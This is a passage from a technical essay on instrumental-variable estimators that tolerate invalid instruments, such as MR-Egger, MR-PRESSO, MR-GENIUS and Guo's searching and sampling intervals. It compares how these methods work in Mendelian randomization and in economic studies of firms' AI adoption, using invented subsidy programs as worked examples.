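Here k is the number of relevant instruments, and h is the smallest number for which any h valid instruments fix a single point. With two treatments and valid lines that all differ, h is 2, and a study with nine instruments needs at least six valid ones. In the example, programs 1 to 4 share a line, so it can take five valid programs to fix a point, and h is 5. The rule then requires more than 6.5 valid programs, and the example has seven.

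Liang uses a "median of medians" and reaches the same count of six out of nine with two treatments and distinct lines. Each pair of instruments gives an estimate of the two effects. For each instrument, the method takes the median of the estimates from all pairs that include it, and then takes the median of those medians. The final median is the starting point for an adaptive Lasso with two treatments.

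Mei and colleagues argue that failures like the five-instrument example are rare. If the first stages and direct effects are independent random draws from continuous distributions, and there are more valid instruments than treatments, the probability that a false point ties with the true one is zero. This is reassuring for genes, but public programs often copy one another, and three invalid programs with the same design can easily produce lines that meet at the same wrong point.

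They tested their method on cholesterol and coronary artery disease, using nine variants that affect both LDL and HDL. To allow for mistakes in choosing the valid variants, the method repeats the choice many times with random noise added and combines the resulting confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the effect of LDL is 0.168 to 0.776, compared with 0.183 to 0.500 in a standard analysis that treats all nine variants as valid. The interval for HDL, −0.375 to 0.328, includes zero, in line with the earlier weighted median result.

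The method also needs valid instruments that shift the treatments in different proportions. If vendors sold AI and office software only as a single suite, every program would raise adoption of both by the same amount. The valid lines would then all be identical, and no number of valid programs could separate the effect of AI from that of the software.

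## Estimators that restrict the pattern of direct effects or use unequal variance

The majority and plurality rules fail if every instrument is invalid. That could easily happen here, because a program that persuades firms to adopt AI may also bring them advice, publicity or spare cash. Some estimators can still recover the true effect if the direct effects follow a suitable pattern. Others use variation in adoption that is unrelated to the direct effects, and some of these need only one instrument.

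### A regression line with an intercept

MR-Egger runs the same regression as the pooled method, but instead of forcing the line through the origin, it lets the line cross the vertical axis wherever it fits best:

Γⱼ = β₀ + β₁γⱼ + error

The slope, β₁, estimates the effect of adoption. The intercept, β₀, is the predicted reduced form of an instrument that does not change adoption. Such an instrument could affect output only by other routes, so the intercept estimates the average direct effect.

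If each of the nine invented programs in the earlier table had the same direct effect, 0.03, all nine would be invalid. Their ratio estimates would run from 0.30 to 0.50, with a median of 0.35. But every reduced form would equal 0.20γⱼ + 0.03, so the reduced forms plotted against γⱼ would lie on a line with a slope of 0.20, the true effect.

In *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015) adapted the method from a test that medical researchers use when they combine studies. Small studies often report larger effects than big ones, partly because journals tend not to publish small studies that find nothing. Weak instruments resemble small studies because a given direct effect distorts their ratio estimates more than those of strong instruments.

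The direct effects can also differ from one another, as long as they are unrelated to the first stages. Bowden and colleagues call this assumption InSIDE, for "instrument strength independent of direct effect". Without it, the slope in a large sample is

β₁ = β + cov(π, γ) ÷ var(γ)

In the original table the covariance is positive, mainly because programs 5 to 7 paid for sales software in proportion to AI. The second term is 0.10, so the slope is 0.30 instead of 0.20. The intercept is 0.013, less than half the true average direct effect of 0.031. MR-Egger attributes part of the software's benefit to AI because that part grows with adoption.

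Program 9, the weak program with the generous machinery grant, offsets part of this error because its large direct effect goes with a small first stage, which lowers the covariance. A researcher who dropped it because of its extreme ratio would get a slope of 0.45 and an intercept of −0.022, although no program has a negative direct effect. Burgess and Thompson (2017), in *Interpreting findings from Mendelian randomization using the MR-Egger method*, show that a single instrument can reverse the sign of the slope, and recommend repeating the analysis leaving out each instrument in turn.

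The MR-Egger estimate is also imprecise. The variance of the pooled estimate is proportional to 1 ÷ Σγⱼ², and the variance of the MR-Egger slope to 1 ÷ Σ(γⱼ − γ̄)², where γ̄ is the average first stage. These sums are 0.325 and 0.041 in the table, so with the same noise the MR-Egger standard error is 2.8 times as large. If all the first stages were equal, the points would lie on a vertical line and any slope would fit them equally well.

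The uneven direct effects add further scatter, which raises the standard error in the example to 0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.75). The intercept has a standard error of 0.036, so a test would not distinguish it from zero, even though five of the nine programs are invalid.

*Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses* (Bowden, Del Greco and colleagues, 2016) proposes a statistic, I², for checking in advance whether the first stages suit MR-Egger. It is close to 1 when the first stages are precise and varied. *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression* (Bowden, 2017) recommends comparing the scatter around the MR-Egger line with that around the pooled line. A ratio near 1 means that the intercept adds nothing, and the ratio in the example is 0.98.

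The imprecision of MR-Egger can mislead researchers working with real data. With 29 genetic variants, Bowden and colleagues found a pooled effect of systolic blood pressure on heart disease of 0.054 (in log odds per unit of pressure). MR-Egger reduced the estimate to 0.015, which was indistinguishable from zero. But blood pressure almost certainly causes heart disease, and the MR-Egger interval was wide enough to be consistent with the drug trials, so a researcher who read the 0.015 as evidence of no effect would have been wrong.

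The MR-Egger slope also depends on the direction in which the researcher codes each instrument. If we coded program 9's instrument as withholding the program, its first stage and reduced form would both be −0.10. The pooled estimate would stay at 0.37, but the MR-Egger slope would rise from 0.30 to 0.53. Geneticists have this problem with every variant, since they can count either version of a gene. They usually code all the first stages as positive. Lin, Pan and Pan (2022) write in *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization* that nobody had fully studied the consequences of this convention.

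### Many invalid instruments in economics

Economists had a similar result before MR-Egger. In *Identification and Inference with Many Invalid Instruments*, Kolesár, Chetty and colleagues (2011) consider studies with many instruments, each weak and possibly invalid. One of their examples is the effect of prison on later life. Courts assign defendants to judges at random, and some judges jail more people than others, so researchers use the judge as an instrument. But a judge may also affect defendants in other ways, for example through fines. Kolesár and colleagues allow this, provided the judges' direct effects are uncorrelated with how often they jail people.

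For AI, a government might randomly assign firms to several hundred business advisers who differ in how often they recommend AI. The advisers would also help firms in other ways. The condition would hold if the advisers who recommend AI most often were no better or worse than the others at the rest of the job. That is doubtful, because an adviser who keeps up with new technology may be better informed in general.

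For uncorrelated instruments on the same scale, the general form of the condition is that Σπⱼγⱼ is close to zero, which economists call orthogonality. It is stricter than InSIDE because a direct effect common to all the instruments violates it, even if that effect is unrelated to instrument strength. In the judge and adviser examples, the regression's constant absorbs the common part, so only the correlation between direct effects and instrument strength matters. The sum for the nine programs is 0.054, and the estimator would give 0.37, the same as the pooled method.

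Kolesár and colleagues also show how to allow for a common direct effect when researchers have split one instrument across many groups. Suppose a single AI subsidy raises adoption by different amounts in different industries. The researcher can include the subsidy as a control variable, which plays the same role as the MR-Egger intercept, and use only the differences between industries as instruments. The subsidy may then have a direct effect, as long as the size of that effect in each industry is unrelated to how much adoption rises there.

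With only a few firms per adviser, ordinary two-stage least squares fails because each firm's own decision affects its predicted adoption. The jackknife version avoids this by predicting each firm's adoption from the other firms with the same adviser. Kolesár and colleagues prove that this version and a bias-corrected form of two-stage least squares give the right answer in large samples if orthogonality holds.

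Limited-information maximum likelihood (LIML) is the most precise choice when there are many instruments and all are valid, but it is not consistent when instruments have direct effects. It tries to make the reduced forms proportional to the first stages, and direct effects break that proportion. A gap between LIML and the bias-corrected estimator can therefore signal direct effects. In the published article, Kolesár, Chetty and colleagues (2015) advise researchers to compare the two and to test whether the instruments agree. In the 2011 paper, they tried several estimators on a dataset of 162,487 people that uses quarter of birth as an instrument for schooling. LIML and the corrected estimators gave similar answers, and there was little sign of direct effects.

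### Small direct effects and outliers

*Statistical inference in two-sample summary-data Mendelian randomization using robust adjusted profile score* introduces MR-RAPS, an estimator for cases where every instrument is slightly invalid and a few are badly so. The estimator treats most direct effects as draws from a normal distribution centered on zero and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. It also limits the influence of any instrument whose direct effect is much larger than the rest.

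MR-RAPS allows for noise in the first stages, which many other methods ignore, so researchers can usually benefit from adding weak instruments. But choosing instruments and measuring their strength in the same data exaggerates the first stages. In the paper's example, the 25 variants linked to body weight come from data on women, the first stages from data on men, and the effects on blood pressure from a third dataset. Researchers studying AI could similarly select programs in one survey of firms and measure adoption in another.

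The random-effects model, without its protection against outliers and with the first stages known exactly, gives 0.37 for the nine programs, the same as the pooled method. If the reduced forms have standard errors of 0.008, as in earlier examples, the model raises the standard error of the estimate from 0.014 to 0.060. The 95% interval, about 0.25 to 0.48, still excludes the true effect of 0.20 because the direct effects in the table average 0.031 instead of zero.

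Real programs would probably have the same problem, since governments design them to help firms, so most of their side effects should be positive. Direct effects centered on zero are more plausible for instruments that nobody designed, such as small accidents in which towns software vendors chose for their offices.

MR-PRESSO deletes outliers instead. For each instrument, it fits the pooled line to all the others and measures how far the instrument lies from that line. *Causality of anthropometric markers associated with polycystic ovarian syndrome*, which applies the method, describes three steps: a test for direct effects overall, the removal of outliers, and a test of whether the removal changed the estimate.

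*Detection of widespread horizontal pleiotropy in causal relationships inferred from Mendelian randomization* (2018) introduced MR-PRESSO and applied it and other tests to pairs of traits and diseases. The tests detected direct effects in over 48% of the statistically significant relationships, and the methods could correct for them only in some cases. In the paper's simulations, MR-PRESSO worked best when fewer than half of the instruments had direct effects. *Smoking, alcohol consumption, diabetes, body mass index, and peptic ulcer risk*, another applied study, lists among its other assumptions that InSIDE holds and that direct effects balance out.

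The nine programs break all three. With standard errors of 0.008, MR-PRESSO flags programs 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 as outliers, including three of the four valid ones. The pooled line runs between the group at 0.20 and the group at 0.50, so the strongest programs on either side lie farthest from it. The remaining programs, 1, 5 and 8, together give an estimate of 0.32.

*A comparison of robust Mendelian randomization methods using summary data* (Slob and Burgess, 2020) tested nine robust methods in simulations. The contamination mixture method had the smallest average squared error. It keeps every instrument and models the ratio estimates as a mixture of estimates from valid and invalid instruments.

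### Digital maturity and InSIDE

MR-Egger, the estimators of Kolesár and colleagues, MR-RAPS and MR-PRESSO all require direct effects to be unrelated to instrument strength. With AI, there is good reason to expect them to be related, because firms with good data systems, trained staff and competent managers find AI easier to adopt and are also more productive without it. An instrument that improves any of these traits, or that happens to reach firms with them more often, will be associated with both higher adoption and higher output.

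Suppose programs increase adoption only by making firms more digitally mature. One unit of maturity raises adoption by 50 percentage points and also raises output by 10% through routes other than AI. Each program's direct effect is then one fifth of its first stage. If the true effect of AI is 0.20, every program's ratio estimate is 0.40.

The MR-Egger line has an intercept of zero and a slope of 0.40. The median and the largest group are also 0.40, MR-PRESSO finds no outliers, and LIML agrees with the other estimators. Every check would pass even though the estimate would be twice the true effect.

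If the programs also differ in strength for reasons unrelated to maturity, such as the size of a discount, the error shrinks. It equals

(direct effect of maturity on output ÷ effect of maturity on adoption) × share of the variance in first stages that comes from maturity

With these numbers, the first part is 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20. If maturity accounts for half the variance in the first stages, the MR-Egger slope is 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.30. InSIDE holds only if that share is zero or maturity has no effect on output except through AI.

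Geneticists have the same difficulty. Burgess and Thompson explain that a variant that changes a confounder (a shared cause of the exposure and the outcome) has both a stronger first stage and a larger direct effect as a result. They find it hard to imagine how InSIDE could hold if several variants work this way, even if each acts through a different confounder. When Bowden and colleagues simulated such a case with no true effect, MR-Egger gave estimates of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with about 0.12 for the pooled method. But in later simulations MR-Egger was sometimes the more biased of the two, and Bowden wrote in a 2017 letter that this is especially likely when first stages vary little and direct effects average close to zero.

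Researchers cannot test InSIDE by estimating the direct effects and checking whether they rise with the first stages, because estimating a direct effect requires a value for the effect of adoption. Using the MR-Egger slope makes the correlation zero by construction, and using the pooled estimate is circular because it also relies on InSIDE. Bowden concludes that a test needs outside data.

Researchers could use a measure of digital maturity from before the programs began to check whether the stronger programs went to more mature firms, and control for maturity if they did. If the programs themselves raised maturity, researchers could treat maturity as a second treatment, like the sales software in the last section.

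Without such data, InSIDE is hard to believe for most instruments that economists could use for AI. It is most plausible when the instruments differ in strength because of price and their direct effects come from something that does not affect adoption. For example, regional vouchers might offer different discounts on AI licenses, and some might also happen to include a marketing grant.

### Unequal variance

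Other methods use the fact that an instrument may change how much adoption varies among firms as well as average adoption. They need neither valid instruments nor InSIDE, and they can work with a single instrument. In the lottery example in the first section, 20% of firms in losing towns and 45% in winning towns used AI. The variance of a yes-or-no variable is p(1 − p), where p is the share of yeses, so the variance of adoption was 0.16 in losing towns and 0.2475 in winning towns.

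The econometrician Arthur Lewbel showed in 2012 how to use unequal variance to estimate an effect in linear models. *The GENIUS Approach to Robust Mendelian Randomization Inference* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Sun and Walter, 2017) generalizes this result in a method called MR-GENIUS. The method applies to yes-or-no treatments and does not restrict the form of the instrument's direct effect.

The method multiplies two quantities for each firm: the instrument minus its average, and adoption minus the average adoption of firms with the same value of the instrument. The product becomes the new instrument. The effect of adoption is the value of β that satisfies

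E{[Z − E(Z)] × [D − E(D | Z)] × (Y − βD)} = 0

E means the average, and E(D | Z) is average adoption at a given value of the instrument. At the true β, the last bracket contains only the instrument's direct effect and the hidden causes of the outcome. The direct effect is the same for all firms with the same Z, and the middle bracket averages zero among those firms, so the direct effect drops out. The hidden causes are related to adoption, but they also drop out if that relationship is equally strong at every value of Z, because it then multiplies the average of Z − E(Z), which is zero.

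With an instrument that takes only two values, such as winning or losing, the solution is

β = [cov(D, Y | won) − cov(D, Y | lost)] ÷ [var(D | won) − var(D | lost)]

Suppose that half of the firms in every town are well run and grow 2 points faster than the others with or without AI. In losing towns, 30% of the well-run firms and 10% of the others use AI. In winning towns, the shares are 55% and 35%. The true effect of AI is 2 points, and the free adviser in winning towns adds half a point to every firm's growth. The covariance of adoption and growth is then 0.42 in losing towns and 0.595 in winning towns. The estimate is the difference between these covariances divided by the difference in the variance of adoption, or 0.175 ÷ 0.0875 = 2, which is the true effect. The ordinary ratio estimate was 4. The adviser doesn't affect the new estimate because adding half a point to every firm's growth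 in a town leaves the covariance within that town unchanged.

Researchers can check in their data whether the variance of adoption changes with the instrument. With yes-or-no adoption it almost always does, except when the two adoption shares are equally far from 50%. A subsidy that raised adoption from 20% to 80% would be a very strong instrument but useless for this method, because the variance is the same at both shares. When adoption is a quantity, such as spending on AI, the variance may not change at all, but it will if some firms respond to the instrument more than others.

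The method assumes that those differences in response are unrelated to the hidden causes, which is its weak point for AI. In the example, the subsidy raised adoption by 25 points among both well-run and badly run firms. If well-run firms had responded more, with 59% of them and 31% of badly run firms using AI in winning towns, overall adoption would still be 45%, but the estimate would be 2.46. The method also assumes that AI has the same average effect in well-run and badly run firms.

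Subsidies are unlikely to meet the first condition, because well-run firms are probably quicker to apply. A rollout in which a vendor switched on an AI feature by default in some regions before others might come closer to meeting it, since firms would get the feature without doing anything.

### Curves and interactions in the first stage

The shape of the first stage can also help separate the effect of adoption from the instrument's direct effects. Suppose a government offers firms no subsidy, a small one or a large one, and 20%, 25% and 50% of firms adopt AI at those levels. If AI adds 2 percentage points to an adopter's growth, and each step up in the subsidy directly adds a quarter of a point to every firm's growth, then AI and the subsidy together add 0.40, 0.75 and 1.50 points to average growth. Dividing the difference in growth between the top and bottom levels by the difference in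 adoption gives 1.10 ÷ 0.30 = 3.7 points, almost twice the true effect of AI.

But adoption rises by 5 points at the first step and 25 at the second, a difference of 20 points. Growth rises by 0.35 points and then 0.75, a difference of 0.40. A direct effect that is the same at each step cancels out of the difference in growth, so 0.40 ÷ 0.20 gives the correct 2 points.

*Robustness Against Weak or Invalid Instruments* (2022) applies this idea to more complicated curves with a method called two-stage curvature identification. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the researcher splits the sample, trains a flexible machine-learning method on one part to predict adoption from the instruments, and applies the prediction to the other part. The instrument is the part of predicted adoption that a straight line cannot explain. Flexible methods tend to fit noise, which biases the estimate, so the last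 step corrects for this bias. In 500 simulated datasets, the correction removed the bias effectively.

The method can allow for some curved direct effects, but only if the first stage has a more complicated shape than those effects. AI adoption may well have thresholds, for example if a firm buys licenses only when the discount covers the cost of training its staff. But other investments have thresholds too. A firm may get no benefit from a cash subsidy that is too small to buy a machine. If the direct effects at the three levels were 0, 0.25 and 0.60 instead of 0, 0.25 and 0.50, the estimate would be 2.5.

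A related method uses interactions between instruments. For example, suppose firms enter two independent lotteries, one for subsidies and one for training. Adoption is 20% with neither, 45% with the subsidy, 30% with the training and 65% with both, which is 10 points more than the separate effects would produce. If at least one lottery is valid, or if the two direct effects add up, any growth among firms that won both beyond the sum of the separate effects must come from those 10 points. Such an interaction could be plausible for AI, since cheap licenses are more useful to trained staff. The method would fail if the training also helped firms make better use of the subsidy money in general.

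With more instruments, the researcher must state the minimum number that are valid. If that minimum is lower, the method can use only products of many instruments, and the estimate can become much less precise. Kang and colleagues apply the method to the ten genetic variants for body mass index and blood pressure. Assuming at least eight valid variants, the 95% interval for the effect is 0.17 to 0.65. Assuming at least six, it widens to −0.57 to 0.69.

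They also ran most of the other methods on these data. The estimator of Kolesár and colleagues, MR-GENIUS and the curvature method all gave an effect of roughly 0.40, close to the estimate that treats all ten variants as valid. The adaptive Lasso and the confidence interval method gave about 0.68, close to the estimate from an ordinary regression without instruments. The confidence intervals overlap, so the data do not show which group of methods is closer to the truth, even with a sample this large and instruments this strong.

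## What changes when the instruments are not genes

The estimators from genetics work best with data that economists rarely have. Geneticists often start with dozens of nearly uncorrelated instruments and measure their effects in hundreds of thousands of people. They also usually assume that the exposure, such as body weight, has the same effect whichever variant changes it. A study of AI adoption may have three instruments, all tied to the same few regions, and a thousand firms that gain very different amounts from AI.

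### Fewer instruments and more noise

Liang still had 62 genetic variants after removing the weak ones. A researcher studying AI might have only a subsidy, a staggered product launch and the distance to the nearest vendor as instruments. With three instruments, the majority rule requires at least two to be valid, so if two shared a flaw, the estimate would follow them instead of the third. With two instruments, both must be valid, which is the textbook assumption.

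Having few instruments also hurts the estimators that allow every instrument to be invalid. MR-Egger estimates a slope and an intercept, so four instruments leave only two spare data points for estimating the noise. Its 95% confidence interval therefore extends 4.3 standard errors to each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 when there are many instruments. The proof behind the bias-corrected estimator of Kolesár and colleagues assumes that the number of instruments grows with the sample size.

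Economic instruments also tend to overlap, whereas the ten variants in the UK Biobank example have pairwise correlations below 0.01. The weighted median, MR-Egger and many other genetic estimators run on published summary tables, and Kang and colleagues point out that this design treats the estimates for different instruments as statistically independent. But a region that wins an AI subsidy may get broadband and training money in the same years. If programs 1 to 4 in the earlier table all ran in one region and a large employer there closed, all four reduced forms would fall. A method that treats them as independent would count the closure as four separate pieces of evidence.

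Researchers with firm-level data can allow for this by including all the instruments in each regression and estimating how their errors move together. Hard thresholding, the adaptive Lasso and the confidence interval method can all work this way. But this adjustment does not restore the information lost when firms in a region rise and fall together. Suppose a study covers 10,000 firms spread evenly over 50 regions, governments assign the programs by region, and output has a correlation of 0.02 between firms in the same region. The variance of a reduced form is then about 5 times (1 + 199 × 0.02) what it would be with independent firms, so the study is about as informative as one with 2,000 independent firms.

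Samples outside genetics are also smaller to begin with. *Harnessing Genetic Variants for Local Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (Bia, Menta and colleagues, 2026) takes its first stages for years of education from a study of nearly three million people, and its reduced forms for smoking from a study of over a million. The British survey had 1,292 firms.

In the earlier examples with the nine programs, the confidence interval method gave an estimate of 0.20, the true effect, with 40,000 firms and 0.22 with 10,000. If firms are as noisy as in those examples, a sample of 1,292 gives each reduced form a standard error of 0.022. The Sargan test still rejects all nine programs together, but it does not reject the other eight once program 9 is removed (p = 0.08). The method therefore keeps all three programs that paid for sales software, and its estimate is 0.35, hardly better than the pooled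 estimate of 0.37.

### When valid instruments disagree

All the methods so far assume that adoption has one effect, β. If compliers differ from one instrument to the next, each instrument has its own effect, βⱼ:

Γⱼ = βⱼγⱼ + πⱼ

Each equation now has two unknowns, βⱼ and the instrument's direct effect on the outcome. A method that assumes a single β will treat any difference between βⱼ and β as a direct effect of (βⱼ − β)γⱼ, even if the instrument is valid.

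Programs 1 to 4 had ratio estimates of 0.20, and programs 5 to 7 had estimates of 0.50 because they also paid for sales software. The data would look the same if no program had paid for software, programs 1 to 4 had reached accountants, who gain 20% from AI, and programs 5 to 7 had reached manufacturers, who gain 50%. All seven programs would then be valid instruments, but hard thresholding would still discard programs 5 to 7 and give an estimate of 0.20.

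The method would report the effect for the complier group with the most instruments, which need not be the group with the most firms. Suppose programs 1 to 4 each covered 500 firms and programs 5 to 7 each covered 2,000. The first stages then imply that 350 accountants and 1,200 manufacturers adopted AI because of the programs. The average gain across both groups is 43%, more than twice the reported effect.

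*When Is GMM Actually LATE?* (Chow and Kasahara, 2026) reanalyzes the Tennessee STAR experiment, which randomly assigned pupils to small classes. It treats random assignment in each of 80 schools as a separate instrument. The estimated effect of a small class on math scores ranges from −0.93 standard deviations in one school to +0.90 in another. Some of that spread is noise, since each school has few pupils, but a test rejects the hypothesis that the effect is the same in every school. Because assignment was random, Chow and Kasahara conclude that the effects differ between schools, not that some instruments are invalid.

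The same experiment shows that the overall estimate depends on how researchers combine the instruments. Two-stage least squares gives 0.224, and three versions of the generalized method of moments give 0.205, 0.176 and 0.172. If the effect were constant, all four would converge on the same number in a large sample. The estimates differ partly because the method of moments gives less weight to instruments with noisier outcomes, and outcomes are noisier where effects vary more. In a second application, which uses the leniency of patent examiners, some of the combined estimates are lower than the estimate from each instrument on its own, so they cannot be an average effect for any group.

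This makes the Sargan test, which the confidence interval method relies on, hard to interpret. Liang notes that differing ratio estimates point to invalid instruments only if the effect is constant. Chow and Kasahara show that if all the instruments are valid, a rejection means only that they identify different effects. *A Consistent Variance Estimator for 2SLS When Instruments Identify Different LATEs* (2018) adds that the test can reject because instruments are invalid or because effects differ. It also shows that when effects differ, the usual standard errors can be substantially wrong, even in large samples.

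MR-Egger can also give misleading results when effects vary. Suppose three vouchers for AI have no direct effects. The smallest raises adoption by 10 points, and the firms that adopt because of it gain 30% on average. The others raise adoption by 20 and 30 points, with average gains of 25% and 20%, because a larger discount draws in firms that have less use for AI. The reduced forms are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06. MR-Egger gives a slope of 0.15, which is lower than the average gain from any of the vouchers, and an intercept of 0.017, which looks like a direct effect. If the larger vouchers lead the same firms to adopt as the smaller ones, plus some others, 0.15 is the average gain of those others. A researcher who took 0.15 as the effect of AI in general would underestimate that effect.

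Genetic studies are less exposed to this problem. Bia and colleagues explain that everybody carries some version of every variant, so variants do not divide people into separate groups of compliers as programs for accountants and manufacturers do. But Bia and colleagues also argue that different variants may affect education for different kinds of people, and that a single estimate can hide this.

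### Replies to the problem of varying effects

Defenders of selection methods can answer that the largest group's estimate is at least a real effect for some firms, whereas a pooled estimate may mix valid and invalid instruments. Researchers can also look beyond the largest group. Apfel and Liang (2022), in *Agglomerative Hierarchical Clustering for Selecting Valid Instrumental Variables*, merge instruments with similar estimates step by step and use the Sargan test to decide where to stop. Liang also presents the method as a way to detect varying effects, since a second large cluster could be a second group of compliers. In the example, it would be useful to know that three programs agree on 0.50, but the clusters alone cannot show whether the cause is sales software or manufacturing.

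Bia and colleagues' method allows effects to vary. They group variants by the strength and direction of their effect on education. Within each group, they keep the largest cluster of variants with similar reduced forms and treat it as valid. They then estimate a separate effect from each pair of clusters. They find that education reduces smoking, by amounts that differ substantially between pairs.

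The method replaces the assumption of one effect for everybody with the assumption that instruments of similar strength act on similar people. That is doubtful for AI, because a program for accountants and one for manufacturers could easily raise adoption by the same amount. The method also needs many instruments. Among the nine programs, three have a first stage of 0.10 and three have 0.20. The reduced forms all differ within each group of three, so neither group has a largest cluster.

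A few estimators weaken the constant-effect assumption without clustering. Kang and colleagues review one called MiSTERI, which uses differences in the outcome's variance across values of the instrument. It lets the effect vary between firms, provided the average effect among adopters is the same at every value of the instrument. An AI subsidy would probably violate this condition, because firms that adopt only when the price falls are likely to gain less than firms that adopt at full price.

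Chow and Kasahara propose estimating each instrument's effect separately and averaging the results with weights that the researcher announces in advance. This makes clear whose gains the estimate describes, but it requires every instrument to be valid. Selection methods allow invalid instruments but assume a constant effect. Neither approach can distinguish varying effects from direct effects using the ratio estimates alone.

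Outside information can sometimes distinguish between these explanations. In the example, a researcher could recalculate the ratios for manufacturers only, as long as programs 1 to 4 also persuaded some manufacturers to adopt AI. The ratios for those programs should rise to about 0.50 if manufacturers gain more from AI, but stay near 0.20 if sales software explains the difference. Most AI datasets record each firm's industry, so this check is easy to run, although the compliers could still differ within an industry.

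### Confidence intervals that ignore the selection

After a method has chosen its instruments, researchers usually calculate a 95% confidence interval as if they had already known which ones were valid. Guo (2021), in *Causal Inference with Invalid Instruments*, shows that such intervals can miss the true effect far more than 5% of the time. When the method wrongly keeps an invalid instrument, the interval is centered on the wrong value, and the usual formula does not widen it to allow for the chance of this mistake.

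In the example with 1,292 firms, the confidence interval method kept eight programs and estimated an effect of 0.35. The usual 95% interval around that estimate is 0.27 to 0.42, which excludes the true effect of 0.20. The eight programs had passed the Sargan test, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the interval.

Moderately small direct effects are the most harmful, because selection methods usually catch large ones and tiny ones barely change the estimate. Guo calls an instrument locally invalid if its error, π/γ, is too small to detect reliably with the data at hand. In one simulated design, where the true effect is 1, a locally invalid instrument's error could be as large as 0.96 with 500 observations, or 0.53 with 2,000.

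That design has ten equally strong instruments. Four are valid, two have ratios slightly above the true value, and four have large errors that all differ, so the plurality rule holds. When the two slightly invalid instruments had ratios of 1.2, the intervals from hard thresholding contained the true effect in 56% of simulations with 500 observations but only 45% with 1,000. Coverage fell because the larger sample narrowed the intervals before it made the errors detectable.

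### Unions, searching and sampling

The union method, by Hyunseung Kang and others, requires the researcher to state a minimum number of valid instruments, say five out of nine, but not which ones are valid. The method runs the Sargan test on every set of five, calculates a confidence interval for each set that passes, and reports all the values that fall in at least one of these intervals. If the stated minimum is correct, at least one set contains only valid instruments. If the test wrongly rejects that set 1% of the time and its interval misses the true effect 4% of the time, the union contains the true effect at least 95% of the time.

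The method suits economic studies, which have fewer instruments, better than genetic ones. Nine instruments give only 126 sets of five to test, while 96 give more than 10²⁷ sets of 49. The method's main drawback is that its interval can be wide, because a single badly invalid set that passes the test can stretch it.

To build the searching interval, Guo's method starts from each possible effect of adoption in turn and calculates the direct effect that this value would imply for each instrument, Γⱼ − βγⱼ. If more than half of the implied direct effects are small enough to be noise, the value stays in the interval. With the nine programs and 1,292 firms, implied direct effects as large as 0.062 could be noise, and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.71. It contains the true effect of 0.20, but it also contains zero and is about five times as wide as the misleading interval of 0.27 to 0.42.

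If no value passes, the interval is empty and the majority rule is probably false. Researchers who assume only the plurality rule first use a version of hard thresholding to remove the clearly invalid instruments, then search with the rest. The remaining set may include locally invalid instruments as long as most of its members are valid.

The sampling interval is a narrower version of the searching interval. The method draws 1,000 slightly different sets of first stages and reduced forms, using the estimated noise in the data, and searches each set with a much stricter limit on what counts as noise. Most sets give an empty interval. A few should be so close to the true first stages and reduced forms that the stricter limit will not exclude the true effect. The final interval runs from the lowest to the highest value across all the non-empty intervals. In one of Guo's examples, where the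 true effect is 1, the searching interval is 0.914 to 1.112, the sampling interval is 0.955 to 1.060, and the oracle interval, which is computed with the valid instruments known, is 0.983 to 1.052.

Guo compared the methods in 500 simulations for each sample size. The table gives results for the design described above, with the two slightly invalid ratios set to 1.2. Each cell shows how often a 95% interval contained the true effect, followed by its average width.

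| Method | 500 observations | 2,000 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 95%, 0.13 | 94%, 0.06 | 96%, 0.04 |
| Hard thresholding | 56%, 0.13 | 51%, 0.14 | 85%, 0.08 |
| Confidence interval method | 51%, 0.10 | 74%, 0.06 | 95%, 0.04 |
| Searching | 100%, 0.58 | 98%, 0.25 | 99%, 0.16 |
| Sampling | 100%, 0.37 | 98%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.10 |
| Union, at least two valid | 100%, 2.46 | 100%, 0.76 | 100%, 0.28 |
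| Union, at least half valid | 27%, 0.07 | 0%, 0.00 | 0%, 0.00 |

The bottom row shows what happens when the researcher overstates the number of valid instruments. Only four of the ten are valid, so every set of five contains at least one invalid instrument, and in larger samples almost no set passes the test. The sampling interval is two to three times as wide as the oracle's, which seems acceptable for coverage of 98% or more.

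Searching and sampling can fail as well. In a harder design, only two of six instruments are valid, and two invalid ones have fairly similar errors. With 1,000 observations, the searching interval contained the true effect in 68% of simulations and the sampling interval in 76%, compared with 31% for hard thresholding. The built-in check for the plurality rule detected no problem in 91% of the simulations. An economist with half a dozen instruments, several of them from similar programs, could easily face this problem.

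### Two tests on real data

Guo also applied the methods to an economic question, the effect of a year of education on earnings, using a 2018 survey of 3,758 people in China. The nine instruments include the education of the father, mother and spouse, family size, and whether the person had recently read a book. Hard thresholding removed three as too weak and rejected family size as invalid. The resulting 95% interval for the gain in log earnings is 0.095 to 0.118, almost the same as the interval from treating all nine instruments as valid. The sampling interval is 0.055 to 0.127, about three times as wide. The union interval is 0.041 to 0.134 if at least half of the instruments are valid. If the researcher assumes only that two are valid, it runs from −0.49 to 1.60, which is too wide to be useful.

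None of these intervals protects against a flaw that most of the instruments share. Well-educated parents can give their children money and contacts as well as schooling, and people with good prospects tend to marry well-educated partners. If these routes raise earnings, the three family-education instruments, which are among the five that hard thresholding accepted, all overstate the effect of schooling.

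The UK Biobank reanalysis tests the methods under much better conditions, with almost 300,000 people. Kang and colleagues restricted it to participants of white British ancestry who were not taking medication for high blood pressure. The estimates fell into two groups, around 0.40 and 0.68 millimeters of mercury per unit of body mass index, with the median and hard thresholding in the lower group and SisVIVE and Guo's sampling interval in the higher one.

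Hard thresholding and the confidence interval method both rely on the plurality rule, but they ended up in different groups. Hard thresholding rejected one variant, and the confidence interval method rejected that variant and one more. The adaptive Lasso, also in the higher group, rejected those two and a third. With ten instruments, keeping or rejecting a single one can therefore change the estimate by 70%.

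Nearly all the methods find a positive effect. The exceptions include the union interval, which contains zero even when we assume that at least eight of the ten variants are valid. If we assume only that at least six are, it runs from −0.80 to 1.27. Economists who want to know whether AI raises productivity by 1% or 3% need more precision than this, and would usually have to get it from a much smaller sample.

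### Which estimators suit economic instruments

The table below covers the estimators from this section and the previous two. Besides the assumptions listed there, all of these estimators need a roughly constant effect.

| Estimator | Main assumption | Data needed | Fit to economic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
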